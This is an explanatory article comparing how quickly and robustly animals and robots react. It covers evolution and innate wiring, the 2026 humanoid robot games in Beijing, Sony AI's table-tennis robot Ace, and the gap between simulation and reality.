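The Next Web compares a robot's large model to the cortex and its fast controller to the spinal cord. The comparison holds in two respects. First, the part that can handle unfamiliar situations is too slow to keep the body upright, so a faster part has to do it. Second, the layers exchange much less information than the senses collect. The human eye has more than 100 million light receptors but sends its signals to the brain through about a million axons. In one of Berman and colleagues' tests, the language model steered a four-legged robot with three numbers: forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate.

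However, the delays in animals and robots have different causes. Signals take time to travel along an animal's nerves, which it cannot replace with faster ones. Most of a large robot model's delay is computing time, which better chips and smaller models can reduce. OpenVLA's 321 ms is already only about twice as long as a person takes to correct an arm movement using vision. According to The Next Web, layers will probably still be needed, because the largest models use more power than a robot's battery can supply. Running them in a distant data centre adds a network delay of at least 30 to 100 ms, which varies unpredictably.

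The lower layers also differ in how well they work without the layer above. A cat's spinal cord can still produce a suitable response to a bump after it is cut off from the brain. If the policy above a G1's joint controller stopped sending targets, the joints would hold their last positions, and a robot in mid-stride would probably fall. A pretrained walking policy is more like a spinal cord, because it can keep the robot on its feet while a language model decides where to go.

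## What evolution contributes to animal reactions

A cat's spinal circuits do similar work to a robot's pretrained walking policy, but they are largely a product of evolution rather than a training program. Moravec thought evolution explained why animals are so good at perceiving and moving. That claim could mean at least five things, which can all be true at once but lead to different predictions.

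| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Evolution has tried far more designs than engineers have | Robots should catch up as their total experience grows |
| One fatal mistake ends an animal's chance to reproduce | Agents selected for survival should have fewer rare disasters than agents selected for average performance |
| Bodies and controllers evolved together | The same learning program should do better in some bodies than in others |
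| Genes specify useful wiring | Newborn animals should move well before they have practised, and scrambled wiring should fail |
| Genes give animals a tendency to play and practise | Reactions should improve after birth, but less in animals that cannot practise |

### The number of generations

In *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) estimate that there have been 1,000 to 10,000,000 times as many generations of animals as of robots. There have also been about 1,000 times as many people as robots of all kinds, and perhaps a quintillion (10^18) times as many insects. Individual animals also get more practice. An adult human takes roughly 10,000 steps a day for decades.

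But a generation of robots doesn't represent the same amount of progress as a generation of animals. Burden and colleagues point out that evolution is an undirected search, while engineers work systematically and build prototypes quickly. A mutation that helps cockroaches run can't spread to cheetahs, but engineers can copy an improvement from one robot to another. Robots can also share their experience directly, and many simulated robots can practise at once. Burden and colleagues think robots have improved markedly faster than animals did, given how late robots started.

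Training programs also get more information from each attempt. Natural selection acts only through the number of offspring an animal leaves, whereas a typical training program adjusts every connection in a network many times within one simulated lifetime.

### A test that punishes rare failures

An animal that recovers from 999 stumbles and dies at the next has an excellent average and no further offspring. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, use a simple model of survival that makes it possible to work out how much this matters:

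chance of being alive after a challenge = chance before it × [1 − α × (1 − c)]

Here c is the share of challenges the animal handles correctly, and α measures how dangerous a mistake is. Suppose one mistake in ten is fatal, so α is 0.1. Two animals with nearly identical averages then have very different prospects:

| Mistakes | Average success | Alive after 10,000 challenges | Alive after 50,000 challenges |
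|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 99% | 95% |

These animals would score almost the same on average success, but natural selection would strongly favour the second. A survival test could therefore produce agents that rarely fail badly, though the arithmetic doesn't prove that it did so in real animals. Selection is weak against mistakes that usually happen after an animal has reproduced, or in rare situations such as an encounter with a tentacled snake. Burden and colleagues also argue that the need to survive and pass on genes limits which designs can evolve, whereas engineers can try designs that might break a few robots.

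### Bodies that make learning easier

To study how bodies affect learning, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, simulated the evolution of bodies whose controllers had to learn everything from scratch:

1. A program generated 576 different bodies, each with a round head and up to ten cylindrical limbs.
2. Each body received an untrained neural network, which then learned by reinforcement over 5 million interactions with the environment. The body's fitness was its average reward at the end of training.
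3. The program repeatedly picked four bodies at random and copied the fittest of them with a mutation, such as an extra limb or a different joint.
4. The copy started with a new untrained network, so it inherited its parent's body but nothing its parent had learned. Once it had trained, it joined the population and the oldest member was dropped.

Each run tested about 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations. The researchers ran the process three times in each of three environments: flat ground, rough ground with randomly generated hills, steps and rubble, and the same rough ground with a box that the agents had to push to a target.

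The researchers then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks, including climbing a slope, getting past obstacles and pushing a box uphill. The bodies that had evolved with the box beat those from flat ground on seven of the eight. Bodies from rough ground without the box beat the flat-ground bodies on five of the six tests of agility and stability, but were about equal at handling objects. With only a fifth of the training, both groups had larger advantages over the flat-ground bodies. Since every network started untrained, the differences must have come from the bodies.

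Evolution also made learning faster. Within ten generations, the best agents needed half as long to reach a set score, although selection depended only on the final score. This is a form of the *Baldwin effect*, in which skills that ancestors had to learn become easier to learn, or even innate, for their descendants, who don't directly inherit what their ancestors learned. Gupta and colleagues found that the successful bodies used less energy and were more stable without active control. These traits accompanied faster learning, but the researchers didn't alter them separately to show that they caused it.

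The study also weakens the argument from numbers. One run involved about 20 billion interactions and took less than 16 hours. If we assume, for illustration, that a step takes 50 interactions, that is 400 million steps, or about 110 years of walking for a person. But the experience was spread over 4,000 bodies, so each had only about ten days' worth.

These results are indirect evidence about fast reactions. The new tasks measured how well agents learned, not how well they recovered from a shove. The limbs were rigid, so evolution could not produce anything like a springy tendon. Fitness was an average reward, so the simulation did not test whether agents survived.

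### How a small genome can specify a large brain

Many animals can do complicated things without being taught. Closely related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate in this way, and asks how a genome can hold enough information to specify it.

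The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of every connection would need

10^14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. By contrast, Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that a table of every possible connection among the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, needs only about 90,000 bits, and that the worm's genome can hold about 200 million.

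A human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of connections. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a network of any size. Zador uses the term *genomic bottleneck* for the limit on what the genome can pass on, and suggests that this limit may help animals cope with new situations.

Zador's reasoning comes from a familiar problem in statistics. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, because they assume a simple rule. A formula with five adjustable numbers can fit the same four values perfectly and then give 42. Similarly, a genome with unlimited space could store responses that suited an animal's ancestors exactly in their surroundings but failed anywhere else. A small genome has to rely on rules that work in many situations. Because genomes can be much larger than ours (the marbled lungfish's is more than 40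 times as large), Zador suspects that a small genome may be an advantage rather than a fixed limit.

The argument shows that wiring rules must be compact, but not that they will work in new conditions. For example, earthworms follow a compact rule of going to the surface when the soil vibrates, so bait collectors can catch them by vibrating the soil.

### Experiments with compressed networks

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea by using a small "genome" network to generate a larger one. The small network receives labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, adjusted the small network to reproduce the resulting connections, generated a new large network from it, and repeated the cycle.

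The table shows how well the generated networks recognised images before any further training. Guessing would score 10%.

| Task | Compression | Score before further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A small set of rules can thus specify a network that works from the start, but the evidence that such networks adapt better to change is mixed. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than an untrained one. With the photographs, transferring only the first layer worked better. A network with a generated first layer reached 50% accuracy on house numbers after 3.2 passes through the training images, compared with 4.8 for a network with a direct copy of the original first layer.

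The most relevant test used a simplified simulated cheetah. Ordinary networks often learned to move it forward by tumbling or sliding on its back, while networks generated with 4.9-fold compression made it run normally from their first attempt. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much faster than the ordinary ones, which had to unlearn their odd ways of moving.

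The method also differs from evolution in that what the large network has learned goes back into the small one after each round. An animal's experience does not rewrite its genes like this.

Two later studies help separate compression from other effects. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) used a small network to generate the connections between modules of a larger one that performed memory tasks. When they added random errors to those connections, the generated networks with modules of fewer than 60 neurons kept more of their accuracy than directly trained ones. This robustness to internal damage is different from robustness to changes in the environment, such as a slippery floor.

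*The Cost of Becoming* (2026) compared evolved robots whose genes set their controllers directly with robots whose controllers grew through simulated development. Development produced more varied robots, but small genetic changes were less likely to have small effects, and combining two parents' genes worked less well. These results suggest that development has drawbacks of its own. The experiment did not test the bottleneck, because the genome and the controller both had 34 numbers, so there was no compression.

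### Running a fly's wiring without training

Researchers can test a fruit fly's neural wiring directly in simulation. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) simulates the brain and nerve cord of one adult fly from its *connectome*, a map of the connections between neurons. The simulation has 172,433 neurons connected to a simulated body, and it was not trained.

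In arenas with walls and obstacles, the simulated flies reached 95% of the odour sources. When the researchers shuffled which neurons were connected, while keeping each neuron's number of connections, the flies reached 18%. When they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2%. So the behaviour needed both the real wiring and continuous sensory feedback.

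The escape circuit only partly worked. Neurons that detect approaching objects made the giant fibre fire, but the giant fibre could not activate the neuron for the jumping muscle until the researchers added an electrical connection that the map does not record. A fixed rule turned the activity of the leg neurons into steps, so the simulation provides little evidence about how a fly recovers from a stumble. An adult fly's wiring may also reflect some of its experience.

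### Newborn foals

Newborn foals are a useful test of innate wiring because they have had almost no chance to practise standing or walking. In *Neonatal Handling Affects Durably Bonding and Social Development*, foals left undisturbed with their mothers first stood 16 to 111 minutes after birth and first nursed after 37 to 161 minutes. However, an hour can be enough for some learning, since the robot Morti, which has a body built for walking, learned to walk in about that time.

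According to *Hoof Matters*, newborn foals have poor control of their posture and stand with their legs wide apart, leaning backwards. Most improve within two weeks and seem to load their legs normally by one month. *Linear and temporal kinematics of the walk in warmblood foals* found that the foals' walk still lacked an even four-beat rhythm at 21 weeks.

In *How innate is locomotion in precocial animals?*, Vanden Hole, Goyens and colleagues (2017) filmed 14 piglets walking along a corridor at ten ages, from birth to 96 hours. After adjusting for body size, they found that stride length, timing and similar measures settled within 4 hours, and most differences between left and right settled within 8. They concluded that coordinated walking is not entirely innate. But nerves and muscles also mature without practice, and the piglets could move about between recordings, so the study can't separate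 practice from maturation.

Foals have also had longer to develop than their age suggests. *A unifying model for timing of walking onset* compared 24 species of mammals and found that the time to first walking is easier to explain when counted from conception instead of birth. Horses fit this pattern because they have a long gestation, according to Medical Xpress' *Why newborn babies can't walk* (2009). *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* reports that large hoofed animals are ready at birth because they stay in the womb longer, not because their brains develop faster.

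Even animals that start walking late have some of the circuits for it early on. *Gait Transitions in Human Infants* describes kittens whose spinal cords were cut at 6 to 17 days old, weeks before kittens normally walk. Their legs could still produce the patterns of walking, trotting and galloping.

These findings support a modest version of the innate explanation, in which inherited wiring gives a foal a usable walk within hours, and maturation and practice improve it over weeks or months. The findings do not show how well a day-old foal recovers when it trips.

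### Why animals still play and practise

Being able to do something at birth is a large advantage. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and another that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both reach the same adult level, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month and they can breed sooner.

Learning is useful when an animal's surroundings change faster than evolution can adapt to them, or differ from place to place. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are. Similarly, an animal might inherit a basic stepping pattern and learn how its legs behave as they grow.

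Play may be part of this preparation. *Does Juvenile Play Programme the Equine Musculoskeletal System?* proposes that foals play mainly to prepare their muscles and skeletons for later challenges. If so, play improves the body as well as the controller. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* suggests that human babies spend their long helpless period learning, much as engineers train a large network on broad data before adapting it to particular tasks. Both proposals are plausible, but testing them directly would require comparing animals that could practise with similar animals that could not.

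Learning can also speed up evolution. *How morphological development can guide evolution* (2017) credits Hinton and Nowlan with a simple model of this effect. Suppose a reflex works only if 20 on-off settings are all correct. A random genome has about a one in a million chance of getting them all right, and 19 correct settings are no better than none. But an animal that inherits ten correct settings and can try out the others has only 1,024 combinations to test. Selection can then favour genomes that leave less to learn.

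### Past conditions and missing animals

Evolutionary traps suggest a limit to all five explanations. The conditions an animal's ancestors met are, in effect, evolution's training distribution, so hundreds of millions of years of evolution are a reason to expect animals to be robust to mud and uneven ground, but not to every possible change.

Another objection is that people observe only the animals that survived. Suppose 70 of 100 newborn animals recover from 95% of stumbles, and the other 30 recover from only 60%. The average recovery rate is 84.5%. If 20 of the weaker animals die, the average among the survivors rises to 90.6%, although no animal has improved. A fair comparison with robots would count the animals that died, or leave out the robots that failed early.

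The size of this bias varies. *The Apgar Score in Foals* cites death rates of up to 1.7% in the first 48 hours, which is too low to change an average much. Researchers can also add bias. Vanden Hole and colleagues chose only healthy piglets of normal weight and discarded 12 recordings without a complete stride. A larger follow-up, *Does intrauterine crowding affect locomotor development?*, included small, weak piglets and found that their gait became stable just as quickly, so the choice of animals probably did not distort the earlier result.

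### What training could reproduce

Simulation can already supply a large amount of experience, but the quality of that experience depends on how accurate the simulated physics is. Training can also imitate the survival test if the scoring rule ends a run at the first serious fall and rewards the time survived. However, a good agent produces few failures for the training program to use. An agent that fails once in 100,000 challenges has to face about 100,000 of them to produce one failure.

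Robots can also start with useful wiring, and there are at least two ways to provide it. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues, 2026) based a simulated rat's controller on known circuits in the mammalian spinal cord. It fixed the connections that produce the rhythm and trained the rest. The rat learned to walk at different speeds and change gait without copying recordings of real rats. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) instead first trained a low-level controller to imitate recorded movements, as Merel and colleagues did with their simulated humanoid. This produced a rodent-like gait, while a policy trained from scratch moved jerkily.

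Engineers can copy a whole network, so a robot can inherit what earlier robots learned without a genomic bottleneck. If compression does lead to more general rules, engineers can add it, as Shuvaev and colleagues did. A policy can also keep learning after training, as a young animal does. Whether open-ended training in simulation can replace that practice is a separate question.

Training cannot change a robot's body, so it can only make the best of the joints, motors and springs the robot has. Simulated evolution can suggest better ones, though someone would still have to build the robot. Gupta's colleague Surya Ganguli said in Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* (2021) that it may be "the only way forward" for unusual jobs, such as crawling through a nuclear reactor.

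## How robots now compare with animals and people

In 2024, Burden and colleagues compared running animals and running robots part by part to examine whether weak motors or slow sensors were the main thing holding robots back. If they were, better parts would close the gap with animals. The researchers counted walking and jumping as running.

### Parts and whole runners in 2024

Burden and colleagues divided a runner into five subsystems and compared the figures for biology and engineering in each. These are some of the main differences for runners above 1 kg:

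| Subsystem | Where engineering is ahead | Where biology is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram | Fat stores about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as batteries |
| Frame | Carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff as bone for its density, and about 10 times as strong | Bone has a fine inner structure that stops cracks from spreading |
| Muscles and motors | Motors can produce at least 10 times the power per kilogram | Muscles produce 2 to 5 times the torque per kilogram of motors without gears |
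| Sensing | Strain gauges detect much smaller changes | A person has about 250,000 touch and stretch receptors, and a robot has a handful of sensors |
| Control | Cables carry signals at least 1,000 times faster, relative to limb timing | Brains have vastly more neurons and connections |

Burden and colleagues adjusted the signal-speed figure for body size, because a larger runner has more time to react before it hits the ground. They divided each delay by the natural period of the runner's limb.

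Some of biology's advantages over robots are smaller than they look. Gears and a spring can make up for a motor's lower torque. A bigger brain may not help much with running either, since some parasitic wasps can fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons.

Yet animals outperformed robots on all three measures of overall running performance: range, agility and robustness. The robot Ranger once walked 65 km in 31 hours on a single battery charge, using half as much energy as human walking. But it walked on a smooth track, where a small rock could have made it fall. Other robots nearly matched the speed of animals their size on even ground but fell further behind on rough or soft ground. A heavy load or a damaged limb sharply reduced what a robot could do, whereas a rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its weight without tiring, and many insects shed a leg to distract a predator.

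### An argument by elimination

Since the parts explain so little, Burden and colleagues conclude that the problem must lie in how engineers combine them. They support this with a thought experiment about a cyborg built from the best parts of animals and robots, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, sensors all over its body, fast cables and an enormous neural network. In a simulation, engineers could also give it unbreakable limbs and perfect information about its surroundings. Burden and colleagues suspect that it would still be less agile and robust than a real animal, because nobody knows how to design and control such a body.

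They give four reasons why integration is hard. Engineers have few good measures of agility and robustness, so they cannot improve either systematically. A gain in one part can cause a loss in another. Parts can also behave differently together than they do alone, for better or worse. Finally, there are far too many combinations to test. They advise perfecting small groups of parts first, such as a joint with its own motor, spring, sensor and simple controller.

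An argument by elimination depends on considering every plausible alternative. Nobody has built or simulated the cyborg, so it can't rule out the parts as the cause, and the suspicion about how it would perform only restates the conclusion. Scoring each part separately could also miss one that matters mainly in combination with others, such as a dense layer of touch sensors on a springy leg.

A bigger gap is that the comparison covers the controller's hardware (signal speed, capacity and number of neurons) but not the policy that runs on it. A robot with a bad policy therefore counts as badly integrated. Poor integration could mean that engineers need to redesign the body, or only that they need to train a better policy for the existing one. Whether training could replace evolution depends on which it is.

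### A humanoid faster than Usain Bolt

Running robots became much faster over the next two years. At the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, in August 2026, a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 m in 8.64 seconds. ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) compares this with Bolt's human record of 9.58 seconds. The model, from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, had now beaten Bolt's time three times in five days. People's Daily's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) gives the best results from both years of the games, and the last column is calculated from them.

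| Event | 2025 | 2026 | Average speed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s |
| 400 m | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 10.5 m/s |
| 1,500 m | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 10.6 m/s |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | |

Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives the best 100 m time of 2025 as "over 12 seconds" instead, but the improvement is large on either figure. The robots ran 1,500 m at about the same speed as 400 m, whereas people run the longer distance much more slowly. In April, another humanoid, Honor's Lightning, ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, about 7 metres per second, which is also faster than the human record.

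People are not especially fast animals, though. A cheetah at Cincinnati Zoo ran 100 m in 5.95 seconds in 2012, an average of 16.8 metres per second. Racing greyhounds reach about 18 metres per second, and ostriches, which also run on two legs, reach about 19. Burden and colleagues' statement that animals are faster at every size therefore no longer holds for people, but it still holds for the fastest animals.

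Han Gang, a motion-control expert at the centre that developed Tiangong Ultra, said in People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) that hardware largely determines a robot's athletic performance. In 2025 his team used joints that produced 300 newton-metres of torque, and stronger ones have since become common across the industry. He also credited better batteries, lighter materials and better control, and said no single component was responsible. If he is right, parts mattered more to this improvement than Burden and colleagues' argument about integration suggests. But the team made these changes together, so the race times cannot show how much each one contributed.

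### Who steered the robots

A robot steered by a person could run as fast as one that steers itself, so race times alone are weak evidence of autonomy. According to People's Daily, robots had to complete every track event without human control except "the 100-meter and 400-meter obstacle races". That wording could exempt the 100 m sprint or only a 100 m race with obstacles. People's Daily also carried a Global Times interview with a referee, who said that many events had previously relied on remote control and that the shift to autonomy was clearest in the running events. The sprinters therefore probably steered themselves, but the reported rule is too ambiguous to confirm it.

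A human operator could hardly have kept the robots upright. Human sprinters take four or five steps a second, and elite athletes need more than 200 ms to press a button when something moves. If the robots step at a similar rate, an operator's correction would arrive about one step late. A policy on the robot must have controlled its balance, even if a person chose its direction.

Autonomous steering on a track is also an easy version of the problem, because the surface is flat, the route is fixed, and nothing unexpected lies in the way. Even so, the relay was difficult, and only the Tiangong team completed it. Shan Songjunjie, a member of that team, explained that large robots on a track 2.1 m wide could easily collide during the baton exchange if they followed preset paths at high speed.

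### After the finish line

Several sprinters, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier after the 100 m final. ABC News reports that sparks flew from some robots, staff used fire extinguishers on those lying on the ground, and almost all of the runners left on stretchers. Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) describes the robots collapsing one by one. Earlier in the games, the robot that finished in 9.39 seconds had also lost its balance and crashed just after finishing, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026).

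These falls are weaker evidence of brittleness than they appear, because a 100 m race is decided only by time to the finish line and a team gains little by teaching its robot to stop. Stopping is a separate skill. From 11.6 metres per second, a steady deceleration of 5 metres per second squared would take 2.3 seconds and 13 m, and the robot would have to lean back by the right amount at each step. Still, a cheetah that injured itself at the end of every hunt would not survive for long, so natural selection favours stopping safely as well as running fast.

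Obstacle races test robustness better than flat races do. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*, report that the winner of the flat 400 m also won the 400 m obstacle race, in 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, or 1.6 metres per second. People's Daily gives the same time for the 4 × 100 m relay, so one of the two reports is probably wrong. Both events cover 400 m, so either obstacles or three baton exchanges slowed the robots to about 15% of the flat-race speed. Human relay teams, by contrast, cover the distance faster than a single runner does.

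Guo Yijie, who leads the robot's development, told Zhang and Chen that the hardest part of the obstacle race is controlling the whole body from what the robot senses around it. His team trains the robots on recordings of human movement so that they can adjust their posture and recover from disturbances. He considers falls normal in competition, and his team also trains the robots to get up quickly. In the opening ceremony's tennis match, a humanoid from the company Galbot fell unexpectedly, got up quickly and carried on playing.

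In October 2026, Unitree released a video of its new H2-X humanoid robot kicking in a car door and doing a flip after jumping from a platform about 4 m high. The next day, the robot lost part of a leg after a failed side flip in a kung fu demonstration (Global Times, *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo*, 2026). One accident isn't enough to estimate how often the robot fails, and neither is a company's video, because the company chooses which attempt to show.

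### A table tennis robot that beats professionals

Table tennis tests reactions more directly than sprinting, because an opponent is trying to make each ball hard to return. Sony AI's robot Ace has a racket on an arm with eight joints. It doesn't have to carry its own eyes or keep its balance on legs. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) describes the system:

1. Nine ordinary cameras, fixed around the court, locate the ball 200 times a second to within millimetres. This takes about 10 ms.
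2. Three further vision systems measure spin up to 700 times a second. Their sensors respond only where the light changes, so they can follow motion that would blur in an ordinary picture.
3. A policy turns the estimates of position, speed and spin into joint movements.
4. The arm, which Sony AI built to be light and stiff, carries out the stroke.

Ace learned its strokes entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning. Training used a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how well each rally was going and help improve the policy. The critic received the exact state of the simulated ball, while the policy received only imperfect readings like those from real cameras. The policy still learned to combine those readings and anticipate the ball's path. Sony AI then ran it on the real robot without further training.

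Sony AI gives Ace's total delay as 20.2 ms and that of elite players as roughly 230 ms. *The Speed of Neural Visual Motion Perception and Processing* (Hülsdünker, Ostermann and Mierau, 2019), an independent study of 37 elite young players with an average age of 13.5, supports the human figure. The players pressed a button an average of 232 ms after a pattern on a screen began to move quickly. Their muscles became active after 181 ms, which is a closer match to the sensorimotor delay. Ace is therefore about 9 to 11 times as fast, depending on the measure.

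That ratio is far below the thousandfold speed advantage of cables over nerves, because signals spend little of Ace's 20 ms in wires. About half of the 20 ms goes to finding the ball in the images. The total is close to the 23 ms of a 20 kg dog's stretch reflex, although Ace does much more computation in that time.

### The matches

Ace played its first official matches in April 2025. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) reports that Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had each played for more than ten years and trained for about 20 hours a week. It lost both matches against professionals but won one game.

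Ace first beat a professional in December 2025 and played eight more professionals between February and April 2026. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists the results, each based on a handful of matches at most.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Ace's win rate | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33.3% | Yes |
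| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Shiomi, February | 32 (women) | 75% | No |
| Shiomi, March | 32 (women) | 100% | No |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |

Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, thought Ace could reach the top ten among women and about 50th place among men. Her estimate for the men looks generous, because Ace won only a third of its matches against a man whose best ranking was 99th and none against a man whose best was 296th. Hirano also expected that men with better serves or more power could break through its defence.

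The players were also new to Ace, while Ace's training included shots from earlier professional matches. Opponents with more practice might find weaknesses. Shiomi did no better in her second session, but Sony AI was still improving the robot, so her results are weak evidence about whether practice helps.

### Why people can compete with ten times the delay

At 10 metres per second, a ball travels 2.3 m in 230 ms and 0.2 m in 20 ms. Hülsdünker and colleagues put the distance between players at about 3 m and the time for a stroke at under 500 ms. A player who started moving 230 ms after the opponent's shot would have less than 270 ms to move and hit the ball. Ace, starting after 20 ms, would have less than 480 ms.

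Good players can anticipate the ball, whereas people in the button test couldn't predict when the pattern would move, because it moved after a random pause of 2 to 6 seconds. In a rally, a player can watch the opponent's swing before the ball leaves the racket. The ball then follows a fairly regular path, so the player can use an internal model to predict where it is going from old information. The full delay matters mainly when something breaks the prediction, such as the ball clipping the net. Nature Asia mentions quick reactions to such balls as one of Ace's strengths.

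Players can also influence what comes next. Hirano described serving where she expects her opponent to wait, then using that expectation for the following serve. She found this almost impossible against Ace, which shows no discouragement or nerves. So Ace benefits from being hard to read as well as fast.

Reacting quickly no longer helps once the response has begun, and the quality of the stroke then matters. Ace now hits the ball about as fast as professionals do but cannot match their most extreme spin. Shot selection is another weakness. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said that the 2025 version had mostly learned the strokes themselves and that its tactics and strategy had room to improve.

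### What Ace gained from anticipation

As Ace met better players, it had less time to respond, and its engineers could not solve this by shortening the delay alone. They cut the time needed to detect the ball from about 10 ms to 8.5 ms. That saves 1.5 ms, in which a ball at 10 metres per second moves 1.5 cm. Moving the robot takes much longer. Suppose its base has to slide half a metre and can speed up and brake at 20 metres per second squared (illustrative figures). The shortest possible time is

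2 × √(distance ÷ acceleration) = 2 × √(0.5 ÷ 20) = 0.32 seconds

Removing the 20 ms delay would shorten that response by only about 6%, while starting to move before the ball bounces can save far more time.

Sony AI therefore added a term to the score that the policy earns in training. In outline, it grows with

dexterity at the hit × time from bounce to hit ÷ distance the base moves between bounce and hit

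Dexterity is roughly how freely the arm can move in its posture at that moment. Dividing by the distance rewards the robot for already being in place when the ball bounces. Multiplying by the time discourages it from hitting too soon after the bounce. The earlier version tended to do this, and its engineers disliked it because it may have limited the variety of shots.

Hirano's description fits this aim. She said Ace seemed to be "already waiting there" wherever she played the ball, and that it moved, stopped and then hit. Ace still needed to predict despite its fast electronics. Even a machine with a tenth of a person's delay has to move its mass, so it benefits from preparing early for the same reason an animal does.

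How much it gained is uncertain, because Sony AI made many other changes between the two sets of matches. The policy network became about twice as large and the critic about eight times as large. The simulation became more accurate, two joints got stronger motors, and the base became more than 4 kg lighter.

Ace's development supports Burden and colleagues' emphasis on integration. Better cameras gave cleaner data on the ball, which made the simulated physics more accurate. A policy trained in the better simulation could then rally with stronger players, whose faster shots produced data for the next improvement. Some of those shots exposed errors at the edge of the simulation's range. The model overestimated air resistance on very fast balls, so it predicted they would drop sooner than they did. Some of Ace's own smashes landed on the table in simulation but flew too far in reality.

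### Which parts of the premise survive

Artificial agents no longer always react more slowly than animals. Ace sees and responds several times faster than a person, and a humanoid trained in simulation can catch boxes. At the Beijing games, Booster Robotics' T2 football robot took 100 ms to choose where to shoot after detecting the goal, not including the kick. Robots that wait for a large vision-language-action model are still slower than animals.

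Robots' reliability in a single setting varies with the task. Hirano said Ace made no mistakes in a steady rally. The sprinters could finish a race at record speed, but most teams could not complete a relay on the same kind of track. In factory-style work, the winning team in a power-tool event fitted 18 screws in five minutes without human help. This is a good result for a robot, but a practised worker would probably be faster than its 17 seconds per screw.

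The premise holds up best for robustness across settings, partly because there is so little evidence against it. Ace has coped with many opponents and kinds of spin, but always with a standard table and cameras around the court. The Beijing games included 21 events based on work in places such as homes, shops and factories, some lasting 20 to 30 minutes. In the home event, robots had to respond to new instructions and then resume the interrupted task. Robots from Galbot won that event as well as the restaurant and retail ones. But the rules allowed remote control in these events, counting it half as much as autonomous operation, and winning shows only that a robot did better than its rivals.

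In an Associated Press story about the sprint, carried by ABC News, Jonathan Hurst said the real measure of progress would be humanoids working on their own for hours in warehouses and factories. Even that would be narrower than what an ordinary animal does. These comparisons use the best machine for each task, so Tiangong Ultra is compared with Bolt, and Ace plays Hirano. A dog uses the same body and nervous system to run, stop, cross a stream, get up after a fall and chase a ball through wet leaves.

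## Training in simulation for use on a real robot

The table tennis robot Ace failed on some smashes because of errors in its simulator, but other policies fail completely on the real machine. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a bicycle robot trained without domain randomisation stayed upright in simulation about as reliably as versions trained with it. On the real bicycle, strong vibrations made it fall at once.

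### Where the sim-to-real gap comes from

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the differences between a simulator and the world from the loss of performance they cause. No simulator can remove all the differences, but a policy can still work well if the remaining ones don't affect it much. These are some of the differences they list:

| Source | What simulators often assume | What real robots face |
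|---|---|---|
| Contact | Rigid bodies touch at a few points, with simple friction | Surfaces deform, and a foot can alternate between sticking and slipping |
| Motors | Torque follows the command at once | Motors lag, gears have play, and torque drops with battery voltage |
| Sensors | Readings are correct apart from simple random noise | Errors vary with light, temperature and movement, and can persist |
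| Timing | Readings and commands arrive immediately | Delays vary, and some messages never arrive |

Timing errors are especially harmful to fast reactions. A policy trained in a simulation without delays can learn corrections that are too strong for a robot that responds late, so the robot overshoots, like the leg in the earlier example. This could explain the bicycle's vibrations, but so could an error in the simulated motors or tyres.

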